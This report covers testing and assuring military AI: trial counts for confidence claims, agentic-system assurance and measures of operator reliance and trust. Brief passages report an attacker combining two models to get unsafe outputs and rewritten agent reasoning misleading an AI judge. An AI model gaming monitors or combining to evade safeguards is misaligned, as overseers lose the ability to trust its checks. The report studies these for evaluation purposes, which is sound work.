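The last column shows the disadvantage of a short test. A detector that is 99% reliable easily exceeds the claimed 95%, but it would still fail the 59-trial test almost half the time. Good systems are more likely to pass a longer test that allows two failures, and that test is just as strict with bad ones.

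The team has to choose its test before testing starts. If it plans 59 trials, sees one failure and then continues to 93, it has given the detector two chances to pass. A detector with exactly 95% reliability would pass this combined procedure about 7.5% of the time, so the team could no longer report 95% confidence.

"Confidence" in this calculation is a property of the test procedure, not of anyone's state of mind. An analyst who never hears about the 59 trials won't feel more confident because of them. The figure also doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true, since that probability would depend on what the team knew about the detector beforehand.

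The trials must also be independent and representative. Fifty-nine frames of the same parked truck are closer to one trial than to 59. If 50 of the clips show midday and nine show dusk, a perfect score supports the 95% claim only for that mixture of clips. The nine dusk clips alone support a claim of only about 72% reliability at dusk. If a commander needs 95% reliability in both conditions, testers must run at least 59 trials in each.

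Even a perfect score covers only part of what Tate asks for. A detector that drew a box around everything in the frame would mark every vehicle and pass all 59 trials. The team also needs a test for false alarms and a test of whether analysts use the detector correctly.

### When the number stops applying

The calculation treats reliability as a fixed number, so it applies only as long as the detector and its work stay the same.

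If the vendor retrains the detector to recognize motorcycles, it may begin to miss some trucks it used to find. The 59 successes were recorded with version 3, so they count toward version 4 only if the team can show that the old results carry over. This can be easy if the vendor has only changed the color of the boxes, because engineers can compare the files and confirm that the detection software is identical. They might still want to check how analysts respond to the new color.

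The inputs can change while the software stays the same. Suppose the detector finds 97% of vehicles on desert roads and 60% on snow. The 95% claim is justified as long as all the video shows desert. If the unit moves and a fifth of the vehicles are on snow, the overall rate falls to 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 60%, or just under 90%.

The setting also changes if a brigade that has used the detector to count traffic starts using it to choose targets for artillery. The software, roads and camera are the same, and the detector may still find 95% of vehicles. But mistakenly marking a civilian bus, which used to cause a counting error, could now kill people. The brigade therefore needs much stronger evidence about false alarms, which the original claim did not cover.

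The test report stays the same throughout, so a reader who sees only "95% reliability, 95% confidence" cannot notice the problem. A claim under the standard therefore needs a duration and stated conditions. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence suggested that agencies could explore labels naming the narrow task for which developers designed and tested a system, and that the system's documentation should include requirements for retesting when someone uses it in a different setting.

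### Why testing alone cannot give very high confidence

A 95% detection rate is a modest target. For systems whose failures kill people, engineers often want failure rates too low for any test to confirm. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of commercial aircraft, where catastrophic failures should be so rare that none is expected in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. That works out to about one per billion flight hours.

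Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, explain that if a system runs for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the odds that it will run for another n hours without failing are about 50–50. Establishing the aircraft figure this way would take around a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

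Even a failure rate of one in a thousand is difficult to establish by testing. Bloomfield and Rushby write that such testing requires a test environment that reproduces real use, trials drawn at random from that use, a correct way of judging each result, and a future that resembles the past. They add that using the system "randomly" does not produce a proper random sample.

Aviation avoids the problem by combining tests with knowledge of the design. Engineers examine how the system works and why it should contain few faults or none, so they need less evidence from testing. In one method that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, engineers who are already 95% confident that a system has no faults can treat n hours without failure as good grounds for expecting another 10n hours without failure. So 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can support confidence in the first 100,000 hours of use, and experience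 from that use can support confidence in the next period.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, because developers arrive at a model's behavior by experiment and can't follow its internal workings in detail. They would trust the model less and surround it with simpler systems that catch its errors. A conventional program could reject any box too large to be a vehicle at the drone's altitude. But to check whether the box really contains a truck, the program would have to interpret the image, which would probably require machine learning too. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty and suggest combining different kinds of sensors and models, so that an error is less likely to get past all of them.

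Tate is more optimistic. He wrote that assured, trustworthy AI systems "are not beyond our abilities" and that tools for managing assurance cases already existed. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because whether assurance is achievable depends on how strong a claim the authority needs. Ordinary testing can support a claim that a detector finds 95% of vehicles for an analyst who also looks at the video, but not a claim that a weapon will misidentify a target less than once in a million times. The second claim would take about three million trials without a failure, and tools that organise the evidence wouldn't reduce that number.

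### Systems that choose their own steps

The detector does one task and gives one type of output. The department is now buying agentic systems, which pursue a goal through many steps and choose which sources and tools to use along the way. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. In its announcement, the department promised rigorous testing.

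In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how much confidence in such systems current methods can justify. They screened 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO organisations, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They used the descriptions of these practices to identify eight assumptions that testers make about a system, and concluded that agentic systems weaken all of them.

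| What testers assume | How an agentic system weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can divide the system's behavior into classes and test samples of each | It works out new actions as it goes |
| They know in advance what inputs it will receive | It chooses which sources to query |
| Its connections to other tools and platforms are fixed | It can gain new ones after deployment |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early variations affect later steps, and memory can carry over between runs |
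| Results stay current until somebody declares a change | Its memory can alter its behavior with no new software version |
| Its objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Its agents depend on one another's free-form messages |
| A human can understand it and intervene in time | It is opaque, adapts and leaves less time to act |

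The 59-trial calculation depends on several of these assumptions. If an agent remembers what happened in trial 12, trial 13 is not independent of it. Errors can also accumulate within a single trial. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will complete a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time.

Richard and colleagues attribute the failure to the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In one of their scenarios, a system maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of ships. When one officer relieves another, the system passes on its own earlier inferences and the sensor observations without separating them. Weeks after deployment, its accumulated memory has changed how it behaves, but the version number is the same, so nobody orders a new test. The test results from before deployment may still accurately describe the system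 as tested, but they are no longer a good reason to expect the same behavior at sea.

Similarly, accurate safety tests of individual models can fail to show whether a combination of them is safe. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model complied with less than 3% of harmful requests when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination, so the 43% figure does not predict how a military system would behave.

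Their conclusion about the eight assumptions is an inference, as they acknowledge. They reasoned from the properties of agentic systems and published descriptions of testing methods, and ran no tests. Classified programs may already have solved some of the problems. The study is therefore not evidence that Agent Network, or any other particular system, is unsafe, but it does give an authority good reason to ask for the argument as well as the test results.

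The documented methods cannot support a claim as broad as "This planning agent is reliable," but Richard and colleagues also think developers could still provide much assurance by claiming less. They propose ten narrower kinds of claim, which could succeed if the methods behind them mature. A team might claim that an agent is fit for one role, such as planning supply convoys in one region, or that evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan from the steps the agent took, even when the final answer looks acceptable. It could also claim that a separate program checks every high-consequence action against fixed rules before the agent carries it out, or that differences between repeated runs stay within a measured range.

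Some of the evidence would have to be gathered while the agent is in service. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified, feed it a sample of the live inputs and compare its behavior with that of the agent in service. If their behavior diverges, the authority has a reason to test again. Where nobody can produce evidence, Richard and colleagues want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty and a defined point at which permission expires, so somebody would have to keep renewing the agent's approval.

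The narrower claims are a sensible reply, but so far they are mostly a plan. Many of the supporting methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. Carmakers define the roads, weather and speeds in which a self-driving car may operate, but a commander can't describe a battlefield as fully in advance, especially when an enemy is trying to make the description wrong. Some evaluators use a second AI model to judge an agent's steps, but in one experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

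None of the ten claims covers whether a human can supervise the agent. Richard and colleagues left this out because testing it requires studies of people, which their collection of testing practices did not include. Testing it also depends on progress with the other claims, since an evaluator can judge whether operators rely on the agent to the right degree only by comparing their behavior with measurements of how well it performs.

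## Measuring whether operators rely on a system appropriately

Testers who know which labels were right can count how often an analyst accepted correct labels and how often the analyst accepted wrong ones. These counts can change which system a military should buy. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time and its operators catch one error in ten, while another is right 90% of the time and its operators catch seven errors in ten. With their operators, the first reaches 95.5% and the second 97%, so the less accurate software gives the better result. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, written after a conference session in Seoul. They warned that many military systems depend on a human to fix the machine's errors, and that testers generally do not check effectively whether humans do.

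### Misuse, disuse and calibration

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring a machine or bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give an example of each. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

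Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers ignore how rare the target is. Suppose software scans 1,000 stretches of road, five of which contain a missile launcher. It finds all five but also raises an alarm on 2% of the other 995, or about 20. Four out of five alarms are false, even though the software classifies about 98% of the stretches correctly. An analyst therefore has a reason to start ignoring the alarms, but one who does will miss launchers.

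Lee and See describe three ways trust can match or fail to match a machine's abilities. These are easiest to see if an analyst predicts how many of the software's next 100 labels will be right, because the analyst's trust and the software's accuracy are then on the same scale.

- Calibration is the match between trust and capability. If the software labels 90 of 100 images correctly, an analyst who expects 90 is well calibrated and one who expects 99 is not.
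- Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If accuracy falls from 90% by day to 60% at night, an analyst who expects 80 correct labels by day and 75 at night has poor resolution. This analyst is nearly right on average, but wrong about both day and night.
- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or time. The software may be good at locating vehicles and bad at identifying them. An analyst with high specificity accepts the locations, checks the vehicle types, and becomes more careful after a faulty update.

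Calibration can also change after a test. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration for a given user, system and scenario, and treats it as changing over time. The paper cites studies in which trust fell more when a system got worse than it rose when the system improved by the same amount, and in which false alarms reduced trust more than missed targets did.

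Operators whose trust in a system is well calibrated can still fail to rely on it appropriately. Lee and See point out that operators may trust automation and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on.

### Two rates for reliance

The simplest measure is how often people follow a system's correct advice and reject its wrong advice. This measure is limited because people would often have given the same answer as the system without its help. If an analyst would have written "truck" unaided, and the software's label is also "truck", the final label doesn't show whether the analyst relied on the software.

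Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this by asking for two answers. The person answers alone, sees the machine's advice, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as before. The testers already know the truth. They set aside every case in which the person's first answer matched the advice, and calculate two rates from the rest:

correction rate = wrong first answers that the person changed to the machine's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the machine was right

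resistance rate = right first answers that the person kept ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the machine was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call the correction rate "relative AI reliance" and the resistance rate "relative self-reliance". A low correction rate indicates under-reliance, and a low resistance rate indicates over-reliance. Ideally both would be 100%, but they don't expect anyone to reach that in practice, because some machine errors are random and give a person no clue that something is wrong.

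They tried the method on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The software was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose 16 reviews for each person so that half the advice was wrong. One group saw only the software's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it.

With highlighting, the correction rate rose from 30% to 39%, a barely statistically significant increase. The resistance rate fell from 72% to 69%, which was not a significant change. Highlighting thus seems to have reduced under-reliance without causing much more over-reliance. If the researchers had recorded only how often people followed the advice, they could not have distinguished this improvement from people following advice more often whether or not it was right.

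A drawback of this method is that it changes the operator's task. In the field, software usually shows its label at once, and an analyst who must answer first may look at the image more carefully. Even so, it has become the usual design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them participants answered both before and after seeing the advice.

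### Two operators with almost the same score

Suppose two operators each examine 200 images and report for each image whether it shows a launcher. They are equally good at this without help and use the same software. When the software agrees with an operator's first answer, the operator keeps that answer.

| Who is right at first | Images | Operator A is right at the end | Operator B is right at the end |
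|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Only the machine | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Only the operator | 20 | 5 | 16 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 161 |

A has a correction rate of 90% and a resistance rate of 25%, while B's rates are 70% and 80%. A gave up a right answer for a wrong one 15 times, and B did so four times. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would still consider the operators equally good. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse reliance with decision quality in this way.

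The older measure, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, would also mislead the evaluator. The machine was wrong on 40 images. A accepted its answer on 35 of them and B on 24, so B appears to over-rely on it in 60% of these cases. But B had already made the same mistake alone on 20 of those 24. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies they reviewed used the older measure and ten used the rates from Schemmer and colleagues, so "over-reliance" can mean different things in different studies.

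The difference between A and B becomes important when conditions change. Suppose the unit moves to snowy ground, where the software is right on only 90 of 200 images. The operators alone still get 130 right. Both are right on 70 images, only the software on 20, only the operator on 60, and neither on 50. If A and B keep the same habits, B gets 132 right and A gets 103, which is 27 fewer than A would get without the software.

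The rates do not include a pass mark. Schemmer and colleagues suggest treating reliance as appropriate if a person with the machine does better than either does alone. Neither group in their hotel experiment met this standard. In the example, the machine alone gets 160 images right and an operator alone gets 130, so B passes with 161 and A fails with 160. A difference of one image is far too small to decide the result of a 200-image test.

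### How many cases the rates need

A's resistance rate is based on only 20 images. A kept the right answer on five of them, which is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate from about 9% to 49%. B's 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. A tester can therefore be fairly sure that B resists wrong advice better than A, but cannot estimate either rate precisely.

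To estimate A's rate to within about ten percentage points, a tester would need around 72 images on which A was right and the machine was wrong. Only one image in ten was of this kind, so the test would need about 720 images. More accurate software would require a longer test because it would make fewer errors. If the machine were right 95% of the time and the operator were right on half of the images it got wrong, only 2.5% of images would be of this kind, and the test would need nearly 2,900.

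Pooling many people's decisions helps only partly. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians questions about skin conditions and advice from a language model. The physicians made 736 decisions, but they had been right and the model wrong in only 48. They kept their answer in 31 of these, a resistance rate of 64.6% with a range of 51% to 78%. The correction rate was almost the same, 64.3%, but its range was narrower because it was based on 171 decisions. A pooled figure also does not show whether a particular physician always switches to the model's wrong answer.

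Military testers have even less data. Helmer and colleagues note that tests of AI usually need very many trials, but a test with human users may have "tens of test participants" at best. They add that nobody has yet validated a way to simulate those participants.

Testers can save time by including more images that the machine gets wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did. But participants then see the machine fail far more often than it would in real use, and they may notice. An analyst who sees the software fail on every second image will probably check it more closely than one who sees one failure a week, so the resistance rate from such a test is likely to be too high.

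### Relying too much and choosing badly

A person can follow a machine about as often as they should, but on the wrong occasions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate errors in how often people follow the machine from errors in when they follow it. It defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the machine, and compares the person's score with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information.

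In the launcher example, the operator and the machine disagree on 70 images, and the machine is right on 50 of those. A decision-maker who always knew which to believe would follow the machine on those 50, or 71% of the disagreements, and get 180 images right overall.

Operator A followed the machine in 60 disagreements, which meant accepting at least ten wrong answers, so the best possible score at that level of reliance is 170. Operator B followed it in 39, which meant rejecting at least 11 right answers, so B could score 169 at most. Out of a possible 180, A therefore lost 10 points by following the machine too often, and B lost 11 by following it too seldom. The rest of each operator's shortfall from 180 came from choosing the wrong occasions to follow it.

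| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (ideal: 71%) | 86% | 56% |
| Best possible score at that level | 170 | 169 |
| Actual score | 160 | 161 |
| Images lost through the reliance level | 10 | 11 |
| Images lost through poor discrimination | 10 | 8 |

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that a person and machine could gain by working together. Always following the machine would give 160 right answers and perfect judgment would give 180, so the possible gain is 20. A's reliance loss is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, and A's discrimination loss is also 50%. B's reliance loss is 55% and B's discrimination loss is 40%. By this analysis, A over-relies, as suspected, but B under-relies, even though B's two rates looked good.

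The figure of 180 holds only if the images contain enough clues to settle every disagreement. If they contained none, it would be rational to follow the machine every time, because it is right in most disagreements. An operator who did so would get 160 images right with a resistance rate of zero. A low resistance rate is therefore a fault only if the operator could have noticed the machine's errors. B's results suggest that some errors were noticeable, since B rejected 80% of the wrong advice but only 30% of the right advice.

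In a real study, researchers do not know exactly how much the clues reveal, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower limit for the ideal score. They get the upper limit by treating each case's outcome as fully predictable, and the lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

Their method can also give different weights to different errors. Suppose that in all 70 disagreements the machine reports a launcher and the operator saw none at first. On these images, A then makes 15 false alarms and misses five launchers, while B makes four false alarms and misses 15. If a false alarm counts five times as much as a miss because it could lead to a strike on a civilian truck, A's errors total 80 points and B's total 35. If a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, A's errors total 40 and B's total 79. A commander has to set these weights before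 an evaluator can decide which operator relies on the machine more appropriately.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it too often, but that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss in score came from following it on the wrong questions. Teaching these people to trust the AI less would hardly have improved their scores, but helping them recognise its likely mistakes might have.

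In another experiment, which used hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have done better by always following it than they did by deciding for themselves with its help. Human judgment could add almost nothing, so the experiment was a poor test of teamwork. A military test could have the same defect if operators have no knowledge that the software lacks.

In the remaining experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some answered before seeing the advice, and others saw it immediately. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. This is less conclusive evidence than it seemed that tests can require a first answer without affecting accuracy, because Guo and colleagues found that the best attainable scores differed between the groups.

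The distinction also helps explain newer results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice that an AI drew from several types of data. Adding plain-language explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations apparently made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI in general, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

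### Long and open-ended advice

All these measures suit software that gives one short answer. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly tested them on classification tasks with a fixed correct answer, and have done very little work on generative AI. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. The formulas should work for trained operators, but the values measured in these studies may not apply to them.

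A language model's advice can also be partly right. Suppose a staff officer asks a model to summarise 30 patrol reports, asks some follow-up questions, and keeps most of a draft that contains 40 correct statements and two false ones. The officer never wrote a summary alone, so there is no first answer to compare with the final one. The model's choice of topics may also have influenced the officer's questions, even where the officer rejected its wording.

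In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues review ways to measure how much people rely on different kinds of AI output. For numerical advice, researchers already use the "weight of advice", the fraction of the distance from their own first estimate to the machine's that people move after seeing it. An analyst who first estimates 20 vehicles, sees a machine estimate of 40 and settles on 35 has moved 15 out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.75. For text, Ibrahim and colleagues propose counting the edits between drafts and the final version, or comparing their meaning sentence by sentence. For conversations, they propose tracking how the model's influence builds up from turn to turn.

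These proposals measure how much advice a person used, but not whether the advice was good enough to use. An officer who keeps 95% of a summary gets the same result whether the summary is excellent or bad. Testers can get closer to the two rates by dividing the summary into statements and checking each against the reports. They can also plant errors, another of Ibrahim and colleagues' suggestions, and count how many the officer removes. Because the officer gave no first answer, testers still cannot know whether the officer would have made the same error unaided, unless they ask a second group to write summaries without the model.

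Testers can also record whether the officer opens the original reports. Ibrahim and colleagues regard heavy reliance with little checking as a possible sign of over-reliance, even when the results look good. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats following a model's advice, using its explanation, and using the underlying evidence as separate behaviors. People who used the explanations tended to report more reliance on the AI, while people who used the evidence tended to report less. Testers would miss this difference if they counted both as "engagement" with the AI. Participants' reported reliance correlated only moderately (about 0.43) with how often they followed the advice.

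Checking sources does not always protect people from a model's errors. Chanda and colleagues' model gave citations with its answers, and physicians rated whether these supported each answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. When the model was right and a physician had been wrong, physicians corrected their answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported the model's answer and 34% of the time if they did not. When the model was wrong and a physician had been right, physicians kept their answer 35% of the time if they thought a citation supported the model's answer and 92% of the time if they did not.

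Physicians thus used the citations as a guide, which usually worked because the model was right more often when its citations supported its answer. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the answer, so those already inclined to accept an answer may have read its citations more generously. Still, a tester who recorded only whether physicians had looked at the sources would have missed the problem.

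In the same study, physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The model was wrong in 17 of these cases, which count against the resistance rate. In the other six, the model had agreed with the physician's right answer, so neither rate includes them. Two of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a broader scheme that classes such cases as harmful under-reliance.

### Advice with no known right answer

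A recommended course of action is harder to judge than a label or a summary. If a planning system advises a commander to send a supply convoy along the coast instead of through the mountains, nobody can look up the correct answer, and the commander can try only one route. Calculating the two rates or applying the method of Guo and colleagues requires knowing which choice was better.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by its outcome instead. They call reliance appropriate if a person relies on the system and reaches the goal, and excessive if the person relies on it and fails. Under-reliance means that a person fails without following the system's advice but would have succeeded by following it. This approach can work for tasks that people repeat often and whose results depend mostly on their decisions. A logistics office could compare hundreds of deliveries that followed the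 software's schedule with hundreds that did not, provided that staff had not chosen to schedule the difficult ones themselves.

An evaluator can learn much less from the outcome of a single decision in war. The coastal route may have been the better choice even if a storm or an ambush stopped the convoy, and a reckless plan sometimes succeeds. The definition would count the commander's reliance as excessive in the first case and appropriate in the second. To show under-reliance, an evaluator would also have to know what would have happened on the route the commander did not take. War games can help, because officers can play the same situation many times, but the results depend on how well the game represents the enemy.

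Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, examine the recommendation itself. They ask how far a language model's choice between two options holds up when the question changes, and sort recommendations into four categories:

- No warrant: the model changes its choice when a user repeats the question, lists the options in a different order or rewords them without changing their meaning.
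- Conditional warrant: the choice survives those tests, but changes when the user adds a reasonable detail, such as heavy rain on the coast.
- Basic warrant: the choice survives added details, but not a move to a broader or related situation, such as a convoy in a neighboring region.
- Strong warrant: the choice survives all of these changes.

The method was tested on 100 choices across 22 topics and on 40 more that experts had sorted or checked in advance. On average, recommendations that the experts expected to be better supported received higher categories. People also agreed with each other more about choices in the higher categories. This held for all seven models in that test and was significant for six. The categories contained information that the models' stated confidence did not.

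A commander could use this before acting. If the advice changes when the system lists the mountain route first, there is little reason to follow it. If it changes only when rain is added, the commander knows to check the forecast. But the method tests consistency rather than correctness, so a model that always favors coastal roads could be placed in the highest category. Agreement between people is also weak evidence of correctness, since people can share a mistake. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that nobody can directly verify whether a category matches the true support for a recommendation, and they deliberately leave "reasonable" undefined.

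The categories describe only the advice, but a tester could combine them with a record of officers' behavior to see whether officers follow strongly supported recommendations more often than unstable ones. This would test a form of calibration, but it would compare reliance with the system's consistency rather than its accuracy.

Asking whether people agree with a system does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which studies personal and moral advice, cites research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. An officer who already prefers the coast may therefore accept the system's plan without noticing that it misread the map. A tester who recorded only the decision would see no sign of reliance, because the officer would have chosen the coast anyway.

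Many plans contain parts with a right answer, such as whether a bridge can carry a tank or whether a convoy has enough fuel for a route. Testers could give officers 40 plans, put a fault of this kind in half of them, and measure how often the officers find the faults and how often they reject sound plans. If the officers first assessed each route themselves, testers could calculate both rates for these parts of the plan. The results would cover only the kinds of fault the testers had thought of.

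Sometimes officers must choose between two workable plans, such as when a shorter route carries a greater risk of ambush. Testers can record how often officers follow the system in these cases and whether they read its reasons. But without an agreed standard for which plan is better, testers cannot judge whether officers rely on the system too much or too little.

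## Measuring trust as an attitude

Researchers usually measure operators' attitudes toward a system by asking them to rate a list of statements about it, because a log of their decisions shows only what they did with the system's advice. Defense researchers already had two such questionnaires when the Pathway stated that no method existed for measuring user trust in AI. The Air Force had sponsored one in the 1990s, and the Institute for Defense Analyses had published the other in 2020. Each produces a score for how much operators trust a system, but researchers have not established how well that score predicts what operators will do.

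### The twelve-item scale

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) based its questionnaire on how people use words, whereas earlier questionnaires reflected each researcher's own theory of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first sorted 138 words by whether they related to trust. Another 120 students then rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 students judged the similarity of all 435 pairs of 30 of these words, such as "love" and "sneaky". The researchers grouped the words by similarity and wrote one statement for each of 12 groups.

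Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements are unfavorable, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Seven are favorable, including "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable". The statement "The system is reliable" was based on a group of words that also included "friendship" and "love".

None of the students in these studies used a machine, so the resulting questionnaire was about the idea of trusting one. Jian and colleagues called it a proposal and said researchers still needed to test it by letting a system get worse and checking whether people both relied on the system less and gave it lower ratings. A database of scales at George Mason University rates the questionnaire's development at 46%, and the criticisms it lists include that the developers never defined trust.

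The questionnaire nevertheless became the most widely used of its kind, according to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), which tested it on AI. In its first study, 270 Americans read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Those who read about good performance gave trust scores 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher, a very large difference. Another 270 people read about systems that did or did not act fairly and in the user's interest, and the differences were about as large or larger. The 12 answers were also highly consistent with one another, at 0.94 out of a possible 1. The scores thus vary with what people believe about a system, at least when they read about it.

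Researchers disagree about whether the scale measures one thing or two. In the students' ratings of words, trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues saw no need for separate scales. But the 2025 studies found two factors, or sets of statements whose answers rise and fall together, with the favorable statements in one and the unfavorable statements in the other. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) also separated two kinds of trust. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* acknowledges that the split may be partly an effect of wording, because people may answer negative statements differently.

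Testers usually score the scale by reversing the answers to the unfavorable statements and averaging all 12. An analyst who ticks 7 for every statement has called the software both deceptive and dependable, but gets an average of 4.5, which is above the midpoint of 4. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, examined whether the scale favors positive scores for other reasons. A tester who reported the favorable and unfavorable statements separately would at least notice that this analyst had agreed with both.

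### A questionnaire for defense testing

The newer questionnaire is the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Its developers thought existing scales treated machines too much like people with intentions, according to an abstract from the *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society 2019 Annual Meeting*. TOAST therefore leaves out words such as "deceptive" and "integrity". It has nine statements, also rated from 1 to 7. Four are about understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five are about performance, such as "The system performs the way it should" and "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds".

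Wojton, Porter and colleagues tested TOAST in 2020 on a military-affiliated sample and a civilian one. In both, the answers formed the two expected factors, understanding and performance. Scores on each factor also predicted scores for related concepts. This is reasonable evidence that TOAST measures something coherent, and the military-affiliated sample makes it more relevant to the Pathway than a scale tested only on students. The study does not show that operators with higher scores behave differently.

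The statements about understanding come closest to measuring justified confidence, but they record only an opinion. An analyst can rate "I understand the system's limitations" a 7 without knowing that the software performs poorly on snow. A tester could detect this by adding a short quiz on the test results and comparing the quiz scores with the ratings.

General wording makes it possible to compare very different systems, but it leaves out concerns that matter only for some of them. TOAST, for example, has no statement about harm to friendly troops or civilians, so an operator could rate a weapon as consistent and helpful and still not trust it to fire near other units.

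Two projects use more specialised instruments. *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, 2025) presents a 16-item scale designed for research on how people interact with AI. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) describes questions for test engineers that refer to a particular machine and task, such as handling an unverified email that appears to come from a company's IT team. Pilot data suggested that the added context made the answers easier to interpret, but some participants appeared to have copied and pasted their answers. The team was still studying how the answers relate to behavior.

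### From stated trust to behavior

In April 2022, two months before the Pathway appeared, *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) recommended TOAST for any person using any system. Porter and Fealing thought it could also predict when operators would misuse or disuse automation. That July, they published an experiment with the same main title, in which people had to make real choices (Porter and Fealing, 2022).

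The 294 online participants sorted objects in an imaginary factory, sending bullets to soldiers and empty casings to a warehouse. A program called Helper could do the sorting for them, and it was right 90% of the time for half of the participants and 60% for the others. In the first round, participants could overrule Helper on each object. In the second, they had to decide in advance whether Helper would sort the next four objects, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each mistake. Participants filled in TOAST before training and after each round.

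After the first round, scores had fallen among people with the 60% Helper and had not changed significantly among those with the 90% Helper, which is roughly what a good measure of trust should show. After the second round, scores fell by similar amounts in both groups, although each person still had the same Helper. Porter and Fealing could not tell whether people had reacted to Helper's mistakes or to losing the chance to change their minds after each object, and a tester who saw only the falling scores might have blamed the software.

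The final scores did not predict reliance. The correlation was −0.03, and with 294 people the true figure is probably between about −0.15 and 0.08. But Porter and Fealing measured reliance in an unusual way, by how sharply people's use of manual sorting increased as the penalty rose. Somebody who always used Helper and somebody who never did would both get a slope of zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that TOAST did not predict how people responded to risk, but much weaker evidence about whether people with higher scores use a system more.

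The 2025 studies seem far more encouraging. Trust scores, together with a few other variables such as age and general trust in machines, explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the AI. Three statements, about confidence in the assistant, its reliability and whether the person can trust it, predicted intentions about as well as the full set of 12. This short version would suit a military test in which operators have only a few seconds between tasks.

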